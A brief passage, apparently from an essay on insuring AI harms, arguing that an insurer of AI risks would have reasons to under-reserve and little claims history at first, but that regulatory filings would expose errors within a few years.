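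An AI insurer would also set its own loss reserves and have the usual reasons to set them too low. Its estimates could be especially unreliable at first, because it would have no past claims to project from. But ordinary AI harms would produce claims, and within a few years US insurers' filings would show how wrong the first estimates had been.
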